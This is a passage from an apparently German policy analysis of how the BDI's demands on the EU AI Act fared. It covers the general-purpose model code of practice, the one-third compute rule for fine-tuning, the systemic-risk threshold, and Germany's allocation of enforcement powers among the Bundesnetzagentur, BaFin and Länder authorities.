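The final code of 10 July 2025 has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of the most capable models, which pose systemic risk.

**Transparency.** Providers fill in a standard form describing the model, including its design, training data and energy use. They keep the form up to date and give companies that build on the model the parts those companies need.

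Under the code's copyright chapter, providers adopt a copyright policy, respect machine-readable signals from website owners who do not want their content used for training, and name a contact for complaints.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, providers assess and reduce systemic risks, report on this to the AI Office before releasing a model, and report serious incidents afterwards. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

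The code's final text partly addressed the complaint about burden. Bitkom (2025) found it simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act, but still criticised vague testing duties and too much bureaucracy. The code still requires demanding reports, but from the makers of the most capable models, not from industrial users.

Five days after the code came out, the BDI wrote in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* that the code still needed to become "more user oriented". It also asked for the rules on general-purpose models to be delayed by 24 months, to August 2027. The rules started on time, on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models and, according to Hill, two years later for existing ones. For existing models, the Act therefore already set the date the BDI wanted.

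### Critics who wanted a stronger code

CAIDP and the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank in Freiburg, criticised the third draft as too weak, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. In March 2025, these members protested that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy largely voluntary. A provider could have followed the draft without checking whether its model discriminates on a large scale.

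These critics and the BDI disagreed less directly than it seems. The BDI's main concern was the cost to companies that use models, and requiring a few large developers to study discrimination would add little to that cost. The requirement might even help a manufacturer that later builds recruitment software on one of those developers' models. The BDI had taken a harder line in 2023, when it argued that governments rather than companies should define and evaluate risks to democracy.

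The critics won a limited concession. The final code requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they look for systemic risks, but these are not among the four risks they must always examine in full.

### When fine-tuning makes a manufacturer a provider

In its July 2025 paper, the BDI warned against "an inappropriate shifting of responsibilities from model providers to finetuners and users". It wanted the Act to exclude fine-tuned models, with clear definitions and thresholds. This is in tension with its 2023 position that responsibility should lie with whoever determines a system's purpose, which is often the company that adapts the model. The two positions are compatible if the adapting company is responsible for its own use and the model's maker is responsible for the underlying model.

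The Commission answered on 18 July 2025 in its guidelines on general-purpose models. It measures training in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies such a model becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

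Consider a manufacturer that wants a language model to answer its technicians' questions. It takes an open model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The manufacturer fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of manuals and repair reports, which is a lot of paper for one company:

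6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The limit is a third of the first figure, 2.1 × 10²⁴. The manufacturer uses one five-thousandth of that, so it does not become a provider of a general-purpose model.

If the manufacturer does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The last column below shows how much training text it would take to reach each limit with a model of this size.

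| What the manufacturer knows about the original | Limit in operations | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion tokens |
| Computing unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | about 80 billion tokens |
| Computing unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 8 trillion tokens |

Even the strictest limit is about 80 times what the manufacturer needs. An industrial group could cross a limit if it pooled engineering data from many companies and retrained a small model almost from scratch. It would then have to document its changes and the data it added, but not the original developer's work. If the original model posed systemic risk, the group would also take on the much heavier safety duties.

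The guidelines therefore met the BDI's demand almost completely in practice. The BDI had largely welcomed the draft three days earlier. But it did not get an exemption in the Act itself, and the one-third rule is only an indication, so an authority or court could depart from it. The rule also covers only duties for the model. If the manufacturer sells a recruitment tool that contains its fine-tuned model, it is the provider of a high-risk AI system, however little computing the fine-tuning took.

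### The threshold for systemic risk

The BDI had no success with its other demand on general-purpose models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025, the BDI called the Act's thresholds "arbitrary" and asked for more flexible ones, based on actual risk that other laws do not address. It also wrote that Article 51(2) relies on the number of users or the scale of deployment, but these are separate criteria that the Commission can use to designate further models.

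In February 2026 the BDI complained that the Omnibus proposal did not change the threshold, and repeated its demand in almost the same words. The heading of that passage refers to Articles 51 and 54, but the text deals only with the threshold and not with Article 54, which requires model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. The July paper refers to Articles 51 and 53, so 54 may be a mistake.

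The criticism has some merit, because computing power is a rough proxy for danger. A developer can make a smaller model more capable with better data, and more models pass a fixed limit each year as computing gets cheaper. But the law is less rigid than the BDI suggested. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The BDI offered no alternative measure, and a developer can calculate computing power before training starts, whereas "actual risk" may become clear only after expensive tests, which the safety chapter requires.

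The BDI also accepted computing power as a measure when it helped its members. A company can remove a model's safeguards with very little additional training, so the one-third rule is no better at measuring the risk of fine-tuning than the 10²⁵ threshold is at measuring the risk of a new model. The adopted Omnibus kept the 10²⁵ threshold.

### More time for labelling AI content

In February 2026, the BDI also asked for providers and deployers to get 12 more months to comply with the transparency duties in Article 50, such as marking AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six months, and only for the marking duty of providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The legislators shortened this to four months, until 2 December 2026, and gave deployers no extra time.

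## Which German authorities should enforce the law

The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules. Germany had until 2 August 2025 to name its market surveillance and notifying authorities and a single contact point. The law naming them took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

### From the first draft to the law

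Under Germany's previous government, the economics and justice ministries wrote a first draft of a market surveillance act for AI. The coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the draft never became law. The next government took office in May 2025 and gave the task to a new digital ministry, which published its own draft on 12 September 2025, six weeks after the deadline.

The change of government explains much of the delay, but the cabinet then took another five months, adopting the bill on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The government was treating the bill as especially urgent by the time it reached the Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's 16 federal states (Länder).

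The bill, Deutscher Bundestag paper 21/4594, had its first reading on 20 March 2026. Three days later the digital committee heard ten experts, who are listed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Bitkom and an association of AI companies represented business, and the BDI was not on the list. On 10 June the governing CDU/CSU and SPD passed an amended version in committee against the votes of the AfD and the Greens. The Bundestag adopted it the next day and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

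### Who supervises what

ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported the vote as a decision to make the Bundesnetzagentur the central authority. It is the single contact point, takes complaints and supervises every AI system that the law does not give to someone else. But the final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), gives a good deal to others:

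| AI system or user | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| No special rule, such as most recruitment software | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as toys | The authority that already supervises the product |
| Regulated business of supervised financial firms | BaFin, the financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for police, migration, courts and elections | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
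| Public bodies of the Länder | Authorities chosen by each Land |
| Media companies' journalism and advertising | Authorities chosen by each Land |

Federal tax authorities are also an exception. The Bundesnetzagentur may act against their AI only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case and in effect supervises its own officials.

KoKIVO, a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, lends expertise to other authorities on request and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that affect several of them. The Bundestag committee added training to its tasks, along with what the committee described as non-binding recommendations on how to inspect AI systems. The committee also gave machinery authorities access to the centre, because the Digital Omnibus was about to move machinery out of Section A. The forklift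 builder will therefore deal with its usual machinery inspectors, who can ask the centre for help with the vision model.

In the committee, the AfD counted six federal and 16 state authorities, 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and €49 million a year in extra costs, and called the result bureaucratic. The Greens thought the authorities still had too few resources.

### How the BDI's demands changed

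The BDI published its first paper on the subject in July 2024. The eight-page paper also covered the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from connected products. In its summary in the Lobbyregister, the BDI asks for a "harmonised, lean and user-oriented" enforcement structure but does not name an authority.

The next two papers were specific. The one of 10 October 2025 went only to the digital ministry, according to the BDI's *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025), an entry in the same register. The one of 13 March 2026 also went to the economics and labour ministries, the parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag. Much of the wording is identical, but several demands changed:

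| Question | BDI, October 2025 | BDI, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Bundesnetzagentur for now, then a new digital authority | Bundesnetzagentur for now; examine a more integrated structure | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Disputes over interpretation | Centre can impose one reading | Centre mediates and issues guidance | Centre coordinates and recommends |
| Role of penalties | One task among several | A secondary task | No order of priority |
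| Data protection questions | No new arrangement | Federal commissioner decides for the private sector | Federal and Land authorities keep their roles |
| The Länder | General warning against differing readings | Uniform national enforcement guidelines | Joint federal and Land committee possible |
| National fines | No comment | Only what enforcement requires | Up to €50,000 for certain breaches |
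| First review | Sooner than three years | Sooner than three years | Within 18 months |

In October the BDI wanted a new authority under the digital ministry, with its own budget, to take over the Bundesnetzagentur's AI tasks. By March it asked only that the government examine how to integrate supervision further while respecting the sector authorities. It did not explain the change, but one likely reason is that the cabinet had settled on the Bundesnetzagentur by then, and demanding a new authority could have delayed a law that the BDI wanted quickly. The BDI may not have given up the idea, since its register entry still listed a new digital authority among its aims in June 2026.

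The BDI's position became more consistent when it changed its proposal for the coordination centre. In October it had supported both a centre that could impose its interpretation on everyone and an independent chamber that may not take instructions from anybody. These conflicted, because the centre's interpretation would also have bound the chamber. In March the BDI asked instead for early mediation, guidelines and coordinated opinions that would be binding in practice. This would still help a company facing two authorities with different views, although a determined authority could keep to its own interpretation.

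The BDI's language on penalties became firmer. In October it said authorities should do more than impose sanctions, and in March it wanted sanctions to come second to promoting innovation, investment and the use of AI. But an authority that mainly promotes a technology may find it harder to stop a product, which is a job the Act gives to market surveillance authorities.

### Three cases with two possible authorities

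The BDI gave examples of AI systems for which a company might not know its supervisor.

The BDI placed a car's radar sensor under both Section A and Section B of Annex I, presumably because a radar is radio equipment and also part of a vehicle. The Bundesnetzagentur already enforces radio law, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves vehicles. The BDI wanted the KBA to be responsible for the sensor, which is sensible. The Bundesnetzagentur's radio engineers can establish whether the sensor disturbs other devices, but if its software mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, the KBA is better placed to judge when the car should have braked. A supplier needs to know which authority is responsible before designing the tests.

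Annex III treats a car camera as high-risk if it infers whether the driver is angry, because that is emotion recognition, but not if it only confirms the owner's identity to unlock the car. The BDI again preferred the KBA as the authority. This is less convincing here, because the main questions are whether the system misreads some groups of people and what happens to the data, and a vehicle authority has no particular experience with either. Under the law, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible by default, because the independent chamber deals with biometrics only in areas such as policing and border control.

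The BDI had asked for the law to settle such overlaps and to confirm that sector authorities remain responsible for Section B products. The final text does neither. The authorities must inform each other of planned measures, and the centre can coordinate them, but a supplier cannot tell from the law which authority makes the final decision.

An online shop may use AI to decide which customers can pay by invoice. If the system assesses their creditworthiness, it is high-risk under Annex III, just like a bank's system. The BDI wanted BaFin to supervise both, as well as life and health insurance systems used outside the insurance sector.

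The legislators defined BaFin's responsibility by company rather than by type of AI. BaFin supervises a bank that uses a scoring model, while the Bundesnetzagentur supervises a shop that uses the same model and the software firm that sells it to both. Two authorities could therefore judge one model differently, which supports the BDI's argument. The Bundestag also clarified that insurance and mortgage brokers, among others, fall under the Bundesnetzagentur.

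The BDI did not discuss the drawbacks of its solution. BaFin would have to supervise retailers with which it otherwise has no dealings. The law also assigns BaFin's costs for AI supervision to its banking and insurance divisions, which supervised firms finance through a levy. Unless this changed, banks and insurers would pay for inspections of online shops. The coordination centre could recommend a shared test method for scoring models, which would solve much of the problem more cheaply.

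### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

In both papers, the BDI objected that market surveillance authorities can classify a system as high-risk against the manufacturer's assessment. It feared that this would complicate an already difficult distinction.

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a provider may decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons. If an authority has sufficient grounds to doubt them, it examines the system and can require the provider to meet the high-risk duties. This power comes from Article 80 of the Act, so the Bundestag could not have removed it.

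A company that sells software for sorting job applications might declare that it only puts CVs into a uniform format, which would be a narrow task, even though the software also ranks the applicants. If the authority had to accept the declaration, it could not require risk management, human oversight or tests for discrimination, because these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Supervision of Annex III systems would then be close to voluntary, and companies that classified their products honestly would face costs and inspections that less scrupulous competitors avoided.

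The BDI asked for pragmatic enforcement in dialogue with those involved. A company that has made a defensible choice in good faith does need some protection, and it can challenge an order in court. Under general German administrative law, a challenge usually suspends the order until the court has ruled, unless the authority has ordered immediate enforcement. The implementing law removes this suspension for all of BaFin's orders and for certain radio and medical products. The maker of the recruitment software could therefore normally wait for the ruling before complying, while a bank would have to comply with a BaFin order at once.

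Early answers about their systems would help companies more than a weaker authority would. In its March paper, the BDI welcomed a new service through which the Bundesnetzagentur advises on whether an individual system is AI and whether it is high-risk, saying this would give companies more legal certainty. But the law offers this advice only to public bodies, and only if the responsible ministry has agreed to cover the cost. The committee left that clause of the bill unchanged, so the BDI seems to have misread it. Companies get general information and guidance, but not the structured, confidential exchange about upcoming products that the BDI had proposed in October.

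### The dispute over data protection authorities

For AI in law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections, Article 74(8) of the Act lets governments appoint either the data protection authorities or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Germany chose the second option and created the chamber.

The BDI supported this because data protection authorities had no experience in product regulation. Without giving examples, it added in October that these authorities had not proved friendly to innovation, and in March that they were rather sceptical of innovation.

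The first reason has some weight. Product regulators work with technical files, test methods and recalls, while data protection authorities mostly examine how organisations handle personal data. But the systems in question raise different issues from lifts or toys. If police software wrongly flags someone as dangerous, the important questions are whether the police could lawfully use that person's data and whether the error affects some groups more than others. Data protection authorities already supervise the police on such matters, and the Bundesnetzagentur's experience with radio equipment is of limited use here. The charge of scepticism is even weaker, because a supervisor's job includes being cautious about a system that can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

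The chamber's independence is the weakest point of the German solution. The chamber has three members: the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. The law requires them to act with complete independence and neither seek nor accept instructions, and staff working for the chamber answer only to its members. But outside the chamber, the same three people run an agency within the government's administration. The chamber also uses the Bundesnetzagentur's staff and resources, and the law mentions no separate budget for it. The Left party abstained in committee because it doubted that this overlap met the Act's requirements. The Greens wanted a separate independent body, as Germany has for the EU's Digital Services Act. A court may eventually have to decide whether the law's guarantees of independence are enough when the chamber's members also run the agency.

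The constitution limits what either kind of federal body can do, because the Länder run their own administrations. A federal authority that inspected a Land's police force would interfere with that. The law leaves supervision of AI used by the Länder's public bodies to authorities under Land law, and most German police officers and courts belong to the Länder. The chamber will therefore supervise only a small part of the public users in its field, along with the companies that supply them. The federal law does not stop a Land from choosing its data protection authority to supervise its own public bodies, so the BDI may still see data protection authorities in the role it wanted to keep them out of.

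In March the BDI also asked for the federal data protection commissioner to decide all private-sector data protection questions connected with the AI Act, as the government had proposed for the Data Act. The BDI had argued for this before. In comments on an earlier Data Act draft, it criticised a lack of coherence among Germany's data protection authorities, and in January 2026 Dose welcomed the commissioner's special role.

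A company that sells recruitment software to employers in several Länder would benefit, because one authority would tell it how data protection law applies. Its customers might be less pleased, because an employer would answer to the federal commissioner for its AI and to the Land authority for the rest of its personnel files, and the two authorities would have to agree on which files and processing belong to the AI system. The legislators kept the existing division of responsibilities. Market surveillance authorities have to involve the federal and Land data protection authorities whenever a case affects those authorities' responsibilities. A Green proposal for data protection authorities to write binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities also failed.

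### One authority or many

German business groups agreed that the structure should be simple, but their concerns differed. ZVEI's *Aus Fehlern lernen*, a 2024 paper by the electrical and digital industry association, criticised Germany's fragmented market surveillance and cited the General Data Protection Regulation as a warning. In March 2026, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) called the planned structures partly opaque. Kilian (2026), who spoke for the association of AI companies at the Bundestag hearing, stressed staffing and effective support as well as the design of supervision. He described considerable uncertainty among European technology companies about how to apply the Act.

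The BDI wanted uniform decisions too, but it also wanted the existing product authorities to keep responsibility for Annex I products. Many of these authorities belong to the Länder, which makes uniform decisions harder. On 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat proposed a more radical simplification. It asked for the clause on sector authorities to be deleted and for the Bundesnetzagentur to take over AI in Section A products, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The Länder had a financial interest in this because their own authorities would otherwise have to do the extra work. The AfD said in committee that the federal government had refused to compensate the Länder.

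The Bundestag kept the sector authorities. This seems right for medical devices, because an inspector who does not understand a device can hardly judge the AI inside it. But a small Land may see only a few such products a year and will struggle to hire specialists for them. Much then depends on whether the coordination centre has enough staff to advise inspectors from all 16 Länder. The BDI's request for uniform national guidelines addressed the same problem. The centre's recommendations and the optional committee of federal and Land authorities are a weaker version of what the BDI wanted.

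The BDI also proposed a council of industry experts to advise the centre. The law instead requires the centre to involve business, trade unions, civil society and researchers regularly. The BDI wanted industry experts on a scientific panel at the Bundesnetzagentur as well, but it had misunderstood the bill. The panel in the bill is an EU body under Article 68 of the Act, and its members must be independent of AI providers.

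### Test bodies, sandboxes and fines

Before a test body can certify high-risk AI, a German authority has to assess its competence and independence. The notifying authority then grants it permission and reports it to the Commission and the other member states, and the permission takes effect only if none of them objects. For Section A products, the law leaves both the assessment and the notification to the authorities that already do them. For biometric systems, Germany's national accreditation body does the assessment, and the notifying authority is the one that Germany names under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Office for Information Security fills that role until Germany names one.

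In both October and March, the BDI praised the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur as general notifying authority, although the March bill no longer gave the agency that role. In March the BDI also made a new and more useful request for faster procedures and recognition of existing accreditations, so that test bodies would need to prove only their additional knowledge of AI. Using the existing authorities should help with this, but the law sets no deadlines and does not include the grants the BDI had sought for small companies' outside assessments. In July 2026, TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* also called for test bodies to be approved quickly. The association's members are testing companies and would earn money from the work.

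The BDI was enthusiastic about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and try out AI under an authority's supervision. It wanted companies to be able to apply digitally and get an answer within 30 days, with the Bundesnetzagentur as a single point of contact, free of charge. The law requires the Bundesnetzagentur to run at least one sandbox and to cooperate with other authorities, including those for data protection. The BDI welcomed the priority access that universities, research institutes and their spin-offs get under certain conditions. The digital ministry can settle the details by ordinance, so it could still make applications faster. Real-world tests outside a sandbox do have a 30-day limit, after which a company may treat its test plan as approved if the authority has not replied. The Bundestag extended this rule to Section A products.

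In March the BDI warned against duplicating the AI Act's fines, which reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the high-risk duties. The German fines of up to €50,000 mostly cover breaches that the Act's fines do not, such as a deployer's failure to explain an AI-supported decision to the person affected. The two laws appear to overlap in one case, since a provider that gives an authority incorrect information on request could be fined under either. Public bodies pay no fines.

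The BDI had its clearest success with the evaluation. It said that the planned date, after three years, was too late, and the Bundestag added a first evaluation within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. By then, the high-risk rules for Annex III systems will have applied for less than two months, and those for Annex I products will not yet apply.
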